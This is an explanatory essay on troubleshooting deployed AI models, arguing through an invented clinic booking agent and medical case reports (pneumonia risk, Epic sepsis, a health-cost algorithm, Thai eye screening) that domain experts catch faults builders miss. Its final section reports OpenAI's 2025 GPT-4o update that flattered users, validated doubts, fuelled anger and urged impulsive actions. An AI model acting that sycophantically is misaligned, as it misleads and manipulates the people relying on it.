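# Domain experts and other stakeholders in troubleshooting deployed AI models

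## What troubleshooting a deployed model involves, and who takes part

Troubleshooting a deployed AI model means finding and fixing faults that appear after people have begun to rely on it. The five steps are noticing a failure, reproducing it, finding its cause, repairing it and checking the repair. A model here is a mathematical construct that produces predictions or other outputs from input data. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows instructions a programmer wrote, a model learns its behaviour from examples. Organisations use models to decide who gets a loan, flag suspicious payments and, more recently, answer patients' phone calls.

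The model is one component of the system an organisation deploys. The standards quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describe an AI system as containing a model and using its predictions to make recommendations, decisions and actions, sometimes with people doing part of that work. A wrong result can therefore come from the model, from how the rest of the system uses its predictions, or from the people involved.

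*Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) calls this work "model debugging" and addresses executives, lawyers and compliance staff as well as data scientists. The wide audience makes sense because no single profession has all the knowledge needed. Builders, who make or maintain the model or the software around it, can look inside the system but often cannot tell whether a given decision was right. Domain experts, who are trained in the work the output serves, such as physicians, teachers or inspectors, can often judge this but have no way to find what caused the decision. Stakeholders are a wider group that includes anyone who uses or manages the model, is accountable for it or is affected by its results, so domain experts and product managers are also stakeholders.

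### How a learned model differs from ordinary software

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. Nobody wrote equivalent code for how a model summarises a financial document, and he holds that nobody can say precisely why the model picks one word over another. A programmer who traces a fault through ordinary code can usually find a line to correct, but a trained model has no such line. *DeepFix* (2026), which presents a testing tool for machine-learning software, adds that many developers lack a full picture of the training process and resort to trial and error.

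Deployed models usually fail without an obvious sign, whereas ordinary software tends to crash or break a stated requirement. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos et al., 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries, and describes failures in which models make wrong decisions without crashing or logging an error. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek et al., 2025), 30 practitioners picked their main problems with models in production, and silent failure came first, with 19 votes. The researchers recruited this small sample through their own contacts, so the ranking is more useful than the exact share.

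The software around a model can also fail unnoticed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure that serves large language models, separates "loud" failures, which set off alarms, from "silent" ones, which return the normal success code and pass every health check. In a silent failure, the software may drop part of a conversation, garble the instructions to a tool or substitute a cheaper model.

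Troubleshooting also involves deciding what the right answer was. The ground truth is the set of answers that builders treat as correct when they train or test a model. Events settle it for some tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, but it stays open to dispute for others, such as timing a medical follow-up. Andrade, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic triage in hypertension*, showed 37 physicians the same 15 simulated patients, all newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, and asked how many weeks each should wait for a review. The physicians relied on similar cues, chiefly whether recent home readings exceeded 140 mmHg, but they could still choose different intervals for the same patient. At a reading of 120 mmHg, trainees chose an interval about 0.7 weeks longer than senior doctors did. The guideline behind these decisions sets a maximum of two months and lets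 physicians choose the interval within that limit.

Andrade and colleagues specify that they measured what physicians would prefer. Actual bookings also depend on free slots and how far patients travel, and the study collected no evidence on what would benefit patients most. A developer could use physician preferences, actual bookings or patient benefit as the ground truth for a scheduling model, and each choice would produce a different model.

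### Predictive models, language-model products and agents

A predictive model takes inputs and returns a number or a category, such as a recommended interval in weeks. A product built on a large language model works with text. Its builders usually steer an existing model with a prompt (written instructions that accompany each request) and often with retrieval (a search step that adds relevant documents to the input). An agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a booking program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act directly on their surroundings. If a language-model product gives the wrong interval, a receptionist may still catch the error before booking, but an agent that makes the same mistake books the wrong appointment itself.

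This section follows one fault from start to finish at an invented clinic. The clinic's assistant is an AI agent that books follow-up appointments. It reads the doctor's note, searches the clinic's written protocols for the relevant page and finds the follow-up interval there. If the protocol allows a range, a small predictive model trained on the clinic's past bookings suggests how many weeks to wait. The assistant then calls the booking program and sends the patient a confirmation. Products like this exist. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's agents now handle clinics' incoming calls, book appointments, take refill requests and pass urgent or frustrated callers to staff.

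Builders find out what such an assistant did by reading its trace, the recorded steps of one run. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps, and the practitioners' guide *evals faq* includes the data that the system retrieved. At the clinic, a trace would hold the doctor's note, the search, the protocol page that came back, the proposed interval, the request to the booking program and the final message. In the monitoring system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, engineers can use traces to work back from a wrong answer to its source, which may be a call to a tool or a model, or a decision about where to route the request. Each of that system's five agents has its own log, so engineers have to join the logs before they can follow one request across the agents.

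A trace alone does not prove what happened in the world. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the trace from the outcome. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The clinic's engineers would also need to check the calendar.

### The five steps, followed through one fault

The first sign of trouble comes from a nurse who phones a patient two weeks after he started blood-pressure tablets. His home readings still average 165 mmHg, and she sees that his review is twelve weeks away, past the two-month maximum. Nothing has changed on the engineers' screens, because the assistant finished its run, the booking program accepted the request and the patient received his confirmation. Faults often surface this way. Of the 30 practitioners surveyed by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19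 learned of model problems from user feedback, 16 from monitoring tools and 7 from system crashes. One participant told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," but this arrangement catches only what a colleague happens to look at.

To reproduce the fault, an engineer now needs the original note, the protocol pages as they were that day and the same version of the software. Complaints seldom include this much detail. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Zeno*, interviewed 18 practitioners, 12 of whom worked in teams that received users' complaints through customer service. They found the reports hard to reproduce because most consisted of single instances and broad descriptions.

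Troubleshooting is also harder because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three in a row. Suppose the clinic's assistant mishandles this note one time in four. An engineer who reruns it three times has a 42% chance of seeing only correct bookings, and might then close the complaint as a one-off. With ten reruns, the chance of seeing only correct bookings falls to about 6%.

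Once the fault recurs, the search for a cause begins, and a twelve-week booking could have come from any of seven places.

| Where the cause could lie | What may have happened at the clinic | How someone could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The past bookings come from a year with too few free slots, so long gaps look normal | Bookings from other years show shorter gaps |
| Target | The predictive model estimates when similar patients came in, while the clinic wants to know when they should come in | A physician asks what the predicted number stands for |
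| Prompt | The instructions favour the longest interval that the protocol allows | The instruction stands in the prompt |
| Retrieval | The search returns the protocol page for a different group of patients | The trace contains the wrong page |
| Model | The input holds the right note and the right page, and the output is still wrong | The trace shows correct inputs and a wrong interval |
| Surrounding software | The assistant requests two weeks; the booking program finds no slot and takes the next free one | The request and the calendar disagree |
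| The clinic's own rules | The protocol gives twelve weeks for new patients | A clinician compares the page with the current guideline |

Faults in the rules an organisation uses to turn predictions into actions are easy to overlook, because every technical part works as designed. One participant in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues said that when these rules have mistaken settings, the system "behaves normally, but logically the action wasn't correct." Another estimated that his organisation had about a hundred times as many such rules as models.

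At the invented clinic, the trace shows that the assistant searched for "hypertension, on treatment" and received the page for stable patients, which specifies a review every twelve weeks. The page looks right to the engineer because the patient has hypertension and is on treatment. The nurse sees the mistake at once, because a patient who has taken tablets for only two weeks can't yet be considered stable. But she needed the trace to find the mistake, which the engineer had missed when reading the same trace.

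The engineer could add the date of diagnosis to the search, or the clinic could rewrite its protocol pages so that their titles no longer overlap. A quicker remedy is a fixed rule, which Hall and Burt call a model assertion, that blocks any booking beyond two months for a newly diagnosed patient. The rule would protect these patients but leave the search faulty, so people newly diagnosed with diabetes might still be sent to the wrong page. Retraining would not help, because the fault does not lie in anything the model learned, although 21 of the 30 practitioners surveyed by Abdelkader and colleagues chose it as a suitable response when a model departs from its normal behaviour.

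Tests of the repair must include patients who should still wait twelve weeks as well as the nurse's case, because a search that now favours the page for new patients might start calling in stable patients every few weeks. In its guide, Anthropic recommends this kind of balance, along with regression tests, which confirm that a system still handles the tasks it handled before. It considers 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures a good start, and it recommends that two domain experts, working separately, reach the same verdict on each case. Two physicians would agree that twelve weeks is wrong for the nurse's patient, but they might well disagree about whether two weeks or three is right, judging by Andrade and colleagues' work with simulated patients. The clinic would have to settle its own policy on that choice before a test of it could have a right answer.

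The nurse and the engineer would also want to know how many other patients the fault had affected. If they find the same confusion in eleven more traces, it is a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Once they name it ("new patient handled as stable"), they can count cases before and after the repair. Practitioners call this reading and sorting of traces error analysis.

### The people and what each of them sees

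Data scientists, who develop the model, mostly see data sets and average scores. Engineers see logs, traces and server health. In the organisations that Leest and colleagues visited, data engineers usually monitored the quality of incoming tables, while machine-learning teams monitored the distribution of predictions. A fault in one team's area could cause problems in another's. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting several stages upstream.

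Product managers decide what the system is for and which faults to address first, often based on summary figures. One practitioner told Cabrera and colleagues that managers made decisions based on a single accuracy score, although some clients cared more about false alarms and others about missed cases. At the clinic, a manager might see that the assistant completes 98% of bookings, with the twelve-week appointment counted as a success.

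The domain expert sees individual cases and knows what they mean. According to Leest and colleagues, when a model's results change suddenly, an engineer asks whether a job failed or data became corrupted, while a domain expert asks whether something happened in the outside world. Front-line users, such as receptionists, see the output in the course of other work and have little time to question it. One person can be both a domain expert and a front-line user, as the nurse is. The patient sees only his own appointment, so he has nothing to compare it with and may take a twelve-week wait as a sign that his doctor is not worried.

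Some companies deliberately bring these people together. Amazon's engineers develop and evaluate their tools with clinicians at One Medical, the primary-care provider Amazon owns, according to executives Kayser quotes. At Anthropic, domain experts and product teams write most of the test cases, and a dedicated team maintains the infrastructure they use.

Research on how teams handle faults has drawn mostly on the people who build the systems. Leest and colleagues spoke with data scientists, engineers and business staff. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people who build products on existing language models, including products for healthcare and legal services, but its list of participants has no category for clinicians or lawyers. The five practitioners interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) were data scientists, software engineers, product managers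 and AI researchers. Much of what these studies report about domain experts therefore comes from builders rather than from the experts themselves.

### Evidence and questions

Other kinds of evidence fill some of that gap. Arguments can give reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show how often it occurs. Case reports document particular failures and sometimes record who found the cause. Interviews and observation show how teams work, though interviews rely on what people report about themselves. In an experiment, researchers can plant a known fault and count how many people notice it, but the task is usually simplified. Interface tests show whether people can use a tool, but seldom whether it still helps a year later. Field records, such as incident reports, come from real use but omit faults that nobody noticed.

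This evidence bears on three questions. Why is builders' knowledge not enough when a deployed model goes wrong? How does collaboration between builders, domain experts and other stakeholders affect a system's reliability, given that experts can miss faults too? What must an interface provide for a nurse and an engineer to examine the same failure together?

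## The argument: why builders often cannot tell whether a decision is right

At the invented clinic, a nurse recognised a mistake that an engineer had missed in the same trace. A general argument suggests that this should happen often:

1. Troubleshooting requires someone who can tell the model's right decisions from its wrong ones.
2. Builders mostly judge decisions by comparing the model's outputs with recorded answers.
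3. A model can match the recorded answers closely and still lead people to wrong decisions.
4. Recognising those wrong decisions takes knowledge of the work, which domain experts usually have and builders usually lack.
5. Therefore, builders often cannot tell from their own tests whether a decision is right.

Builders clearly need to tell right decisions from wrong ones, although a crash or an error message sometimes reveals a fault without any expertise. They normally keep some of the data out of training and score the model by comparing its outputs with the recorded answers for these held-out cases. One common score is the AUC ("area under the curve"). For a model that predicts deaths, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictive accuracy is generally the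 basis for adding a prediction model to a treatment protocol, according to van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

A model can match the record and still mislead people because past treatment may hide a patient's risk, recorded answers leave out how experts reach a judgement, and models with equal scores may behave differently in use.

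### Past treatment can hide risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one data set, a neural network, whose workings people cannot easily read, reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

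Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) later added in a talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The hospital needed to know how these patients would fare without this care, but the records reflected the care they had received.

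Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 15% die without it, and that 10% of other patients die. The hospital trains a model on its records and sends home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 8%.

| Invented patients | Number | Deaths in the records | Model's prediction | Deaths once the hospital uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 50 (intensive care) | 5% | 150 (sent home) |
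| Without asthma | 9,000 | 900 (usual care) | 10% | 900 (usual care) |
| All | 10,000 | 950 | | 1,050 |

The predictions exactly match the death rate in both groups in held-out records. With more inputs, such as age and blood pressure, the model could also rank patients well and get a high AUC. Yet using it to choose who goes home would cause 100 more deaths among people with asthma. If a physician corrected their predicted risk to 15%, the model would be safer but would score worse on the test, because their death rate in the held-out records is 5%.

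The neural network in the real project was never used on patients. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from it, such as deleting the asthma input, but they could not inspect the network for similar patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment that made them look safe. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could see the weight and change it.

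Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was more accurate, using 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up separate contributions from individual inputs and pairs of inputs, and displays each as a graph. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate further before changing the model.

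That caution is sensible, because the intensive care explanation is itself an expert's inference. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports on 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 125 patients with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care cannot explain this gap, because all the patients were admitted. The study does not overturn the expert's explanation, since sepsis is a different condition from pneumonia and the death rates are not adjusted for age or general health. But it does give builders a reason to test an expert's explanation of what causes a pattern.

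In the invented case, the hospital could discover its mistake after release if someone followed the patients sent home and saw 15% of them die where the model had predicted 5%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre where this kind of check would mislead. Suppose the centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months (these numbers are invented too). A model trained on the records predicts longer survival for slow-growing tumours. The centre then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, to spare people with little time left from the side effects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and without it only 25 of 100 such patients survive for six months. Fifteen more patients die, yet the model's AUC rises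 from 0.60 to 0.68 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

The same researchers prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions, in a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. In that setting, a rising AUC can mean benefit or harm. The AUC alone doesn't show which, so a builder must also find out whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and what doctors did before the model was deployed.

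*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends a technical remedy called "prediction under intervention", which estimates what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. With ordinary hospital records, this requires adjusting for factors that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and a builder would usually need a clinician to identify those factors. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reports that most available models for autoimmune diseases of the brain and spinal cord still predict how patients fare under the care they actually received, and it warns against using such models to select treatments.

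### What the labels leave out

The pneumonia records contained a definite outcome, since a patient either died or survived. For many other tasks, the recorded answer, or label, is an expert's opinion. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied the consequences of using such labels at a major American hospital that they call Urbanside. For 11 months in 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department, most of whom also read scans, as they evaluated five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

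They distinguish "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is knowledge that people can state and record, such as the diagnosis "malignant". Know-how is the practical skill an expert uses to reach a diagnosis. A radiologist may compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, consider the clinical history, order another kind of image or phone a colleague. The label records the diagnosis but none of these steps.

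All five tools had high reported scores on AUC or a similar measure. The managers then piloted the tools on their own cases, and none met their expectations.

| Tool | Reported score | What the managers found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91, depending on the region | Outlines included irrelevant tissue and missed important parts of the tumour | Further exploration |
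| Estimating bone age from a child's hand X-ray | 0.989 | Estimates often differed from those of the hospital's own experts | Further exploration |
| Moving urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | The labels counted a condition as abnormal that the hospital preferred to treat as normal | Further exploration |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Readers in the study had not seen earlier images | Unclear future |
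| Classifying breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | The tool used two cropped images and ignored clinical history | Unclear future |

When testing the mammogram tool, its developers withheld earlier images so that people and software would work from the same material. But at Urbanside, reading a mammogram without looking at earlier ones would count as malpractice. A builder could think the comparison was fair without realizing, as a radiologist would, that it left out part of the job.

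When managers tried to explain the poor results, they also began to doubt their own standard. For the bone-age pilot, they had averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists and treated the mean as correct. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Several accepted methods exist for judging bone age, and further testing can do little to settle a disagreement.

To judge whether a tool was useful, the managers had to know what it would replace and what would happen after an error. Accuracy did not decide which tools went forward. They kept exploring the tumour tool because they considered their existing measurement method "horrible", so even a flawed tool might improve on it. They could tolerate mistakes from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read the images. They could not identify a benefit from the breast tools that justified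 the risks, and the ultrasound tool also took extra time to use.

The study covered one department and image classifiers that predate the current generation of models. The researchers observed how managers reasoned about the failures, which does not establish what caused each one, and differences in scanners or patients could also have contributed. The study is stronger evidence that a high score can hide a questionable standard than it is about the causes of particular failures. In a later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), the same three researchers advise looking past performance reports and examining the ground truth behind them.

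### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even good labels may not determine how a model behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. These models may have learned different patterns, and the differences matter when a model is used on cases unlike those in the test.

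In their main experiments, they trained the same kind of model on the same data several times and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting values. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The scores of ten models for classifying skin conditions also varied more on some skin types than overall, although part of that variation could be chance because some groups were small.

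The most instructive test for troubleshooting concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on hospital records from 703,782 patients, using three network designs and five seeds for each. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the same accuracy scale. Hospitals often take routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples from patients who need closer watching, so the time of a test partly reflects how staff organise their work. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more. Two models that differed only in their seed changed many decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records.

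Retraining the pneumonia model would probably reproduce the asthma fault every time, because the misleading pattern was in the data and helped the model predict deaths. With underspecification, by contrast, retraining may remove a fault or introduce another one while the score stays the same. That is a problem for teams that respond to misbehaviour by retraining, as most of the practitioners in Abdelkader and colleagues' survey would.

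The choice of model can then affect a patient's treatment. *Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* cites earlier studies in which medical models with similar performance gave contradictory risks for the same patient. British guidance recommends cholesterol-lowering statins for people whose predicted risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 10%. If one model predicted a risk of 8% for a patient and another predicted 12%, whether the patient was offered a statin would depend on which model the clinic used.

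Builders can detect this instability without an expert by training several versions of a model and comparing them, but deciding which differences matter is harder. Someone has to know that the time of a blood test reflects staffing more than kidney function before anyone thinks to check the model with shifted test times. D'Amour and colleagues call for stress tests, which check a model on specially chosen or altered cases, and say that designing them requires domain knowledge. Once an expert has named the requirement, a builder can often meet it with little loss of performance. In a preliminary trial, a kidney model trained without the time of day scored just as well on the standard test.

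The experiments mostly concern models that a team trains itself. A team that builds on an existing language model may never retrain it, but the same reasoning applies to prompts, since two prompts with the same test score could still lead to different answers for a kind of patient the test didn't include. Drift, a change in the inputs or the right answers after release, adds to the cases that the original test didn't cover.

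### Who knows what at each step

*Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) distinguishes when a faulty system fails from how it fails. Its example is software that captions photographs. One component lists the objects in a picture, another writes possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third picks the best caption. To find out when the software failed, the researchers asked paid online workers what each caption should mention. To find out how it failed, they examined each component's output and confidence scores, and had workers correct the outputs. Ordinary knowledge is enough to judge a caption about snowboarding, but judging one for a chest X-ray would take a radiologist.

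Across the five steps of troubleshooting, the necessary knowledge divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Builder knows | Domain expert knows | Other stakeholders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Whether the software crashed, data went missing or outputs suddenly changed | Whether a normal-looking output is wrong for this case | Front-line users and patients know what happened after the decision |
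| Reproducing it | Which inputs, settings and software version the system used | Which details of the case matter, and which similar cases to try | The person who complained knows the circumstances |
| Finding the cause | Which component went wrong and how the database stores each value | How the work shaped the data, such as who received intensive care and why | Managers know which business rules act on the output |
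| Repairing it | What the team can change, and what else the change may affect | Whether the new behaviour is sound practice | Managers know which errors and costs the organisation will accept |
| Checking the repair | Whether earlier tests still pass and results hold after retraining | Which cases the test must include and which answers are acceptable | Front-line users know whether the repair works in their routine |

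Domain experts usually cannot complete the diagnosis alone. The twelve-week appointment would have looked the same to the nurse whatever had caused it. At Urbanside, a radiologist evaluating a tool called the pilot results "far more discrepant than I expected, and I don't know why." He could recognise the disagreement but could not trace it to the data or the software.

The pneumonia data also contained a puzzle that required both kinds of knowledge to solve. In Caruana and colleagues' readable model, the graph for heart rate had an odd shape. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a recorded rate of zero. Any physician would know that zero was not these patients' actual heart rate, but it would take someone familiar with the database to explain that it meant "normal" or "not measured". The model therefore had no data to learn from in the range of most healthy heart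 rates.

### Objections to the argument

Many faults are purely technical. An engineer can spot a mismatch between the assistant's request and the calendar without knowing anything about blood pressure. Some wrong outputs are also obvious to anyone, perhaps including a tumour outline that takes in half the scalp. The argument therefore applies only to failures in which the software runs normally and the output looks plausible. Builders' tools are least likely to flag these failures.

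Builders can also learn the domain. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed four data scientists about how they did so. One learned the basic concepts from experts and could then categorize some cases without help, saying "my dependency reduced a bit." Another, who worked on legal texts, found that experts' explanations assumed too much background, so asked them to change an example a little at a time until the model's answer changed, and then to discuss why. Time was also short, and one interviewee got about an hour a week with an expert. Four interviews cannot show how much builders typically learn, but they do show that the gap need not be permanent. Caruana and colleagues, most of whom worked at technology companies, themselves suspected the figures for lung disease and chest pain, guided by the asthma case.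 Builders who stay with one domain may eventually need experts mainly for unfamiliar or disputed cases.

Disagreement among experts is a more serious difficulty because it challenges the assumption that they can recognise a wrong decision. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases, and note that radiologists often reach different conclusions from the same information. One expert's verdict is therefore weak evidence when the profession has no settled answer, so builders have to ask experts for a range of acceptable decisions and the reasons behind them. But this disagreement does not justify relying on test scores instead. When experts supply the labels, their disagreements affect the score, and a builder who reads only the score cannot see them.

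The newest objection is that current AI models know more about some domains than many practitioners do. A builder can ask a language model whether asthma should lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, and will probably get a useful warning. The argument is therefore much weaker where the missing knowledge is in textbooks or published research. A model helps less with local facts, such as which patients a particular hospital sends straight to intensive care or whether the people who labelled its images saw earlier scans, though an agent with access to the hospital's records and staff might discover some of these. Experiments would have to show whether an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, can then spot the bad decisions reliably. But no model can look up the clinic's choice between two weeks and three, because that is a policy for the clinic to set.

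## Case reports: failures in use and who found the cause

Case reports confirm that both predictive models and large language models sometimes fail in use in ways that their builders' tests miss and somebody else notices. But in one case doctors left most of a fault uncorrected, and in another users noticed trouble that only engineers could trace.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis worsens quickly, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic, an American company whose software stores many hospitals' patient records, built a model that regularly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis. The company developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

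Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model identified 843 of these cases and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, so only about one alert in eight was right. Most of the correct alerts added little, because only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

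*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Michigan, helps explain the gap between the two scores. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance when they kept only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order this test for infection in the blood when they already suspect one. The model had apparently learned in part from what clinicians do once they are worried, much as the pneumonia models learned from intensive care. An analyst can easily cut off the data at the time of the order, but seeing why that is the right cutoff takes some clinical knowledge.

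Epic objected that the 2021 study ignored the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before turning on the alerts. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the causes that outside researchers and reporters had raised.

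### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that one large hospital used to choose patients for its programme. Patients who scored in the top 3% automatically became candidates.

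The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Cost was a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one people care about, in this case the need for care. The choice seemed reasonable, since sick people generally cost more and insurers record every payment. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and it did not use race as an input.

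But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One will cost $9,000 next year, and the other will cost $7,200 because she finds it harder to take time off work to see a doctor. With a cut-off at $8,000, only the first qualifies for an extra nurse, even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly. In the real data, Black patients at the cut-off had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

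Testing the cost predictions could not have exposed this, because the predictions were accurate. The researchers, who included a physician and an economist, found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses. Doctors at the hospital had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the bias, probably because each doctor saw one patient at a time and the pattern appears only across thousands of patients. Clinical training helps people ask whether cost is a good measure of need, but they also need the combined data to answer.

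The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which found the same problem among 3.7 million patients in its own national data. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then worked together on a version that used the same prediction method but predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%.

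### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google had built a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In tests, it correctly identified more than 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and more than 90% of those without it (its specificity). Thailand has few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes. Nurses there often waited weeks for a specialist to read the photographs, whereas the model could return a result in minutes.

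Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used an eye-screening system. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for low quality. Google had designed it to reject doubtful images, which protects patients from wrong results. But only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and bright light shrinks the pupil, which spoils the photograph. Under the study's rules, nurses had to refer anyone with an ungradable image to a specialist, so some people with no sign of disease faced a long journey and a day off work. Nurses said they could read some of the blurred images themselves. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because each photograph had to be uploaded to a remote server.

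Nobody needed to look inside the model to find these causes. The nurses knew about the rooms, the connections and the cost of a referral, and Google's researchers, most of whom worked on how people use technology, learned about them on site. The researchers then changed the rules so that a specialist would review an ungradable image together with the patient's records before anyone was sent to hospital. The model later proved accurate in practice. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites and found that the model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images.

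Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, discusses all three healthcare cases as examples of an "accountability vacuum", a gap in responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system. The sepsis model fits that description best, because its vendor had tested it elsewhere and each hospital could assume that this was enough.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

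Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and also tested the model's personality and safety. It gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The results were generally good, but some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

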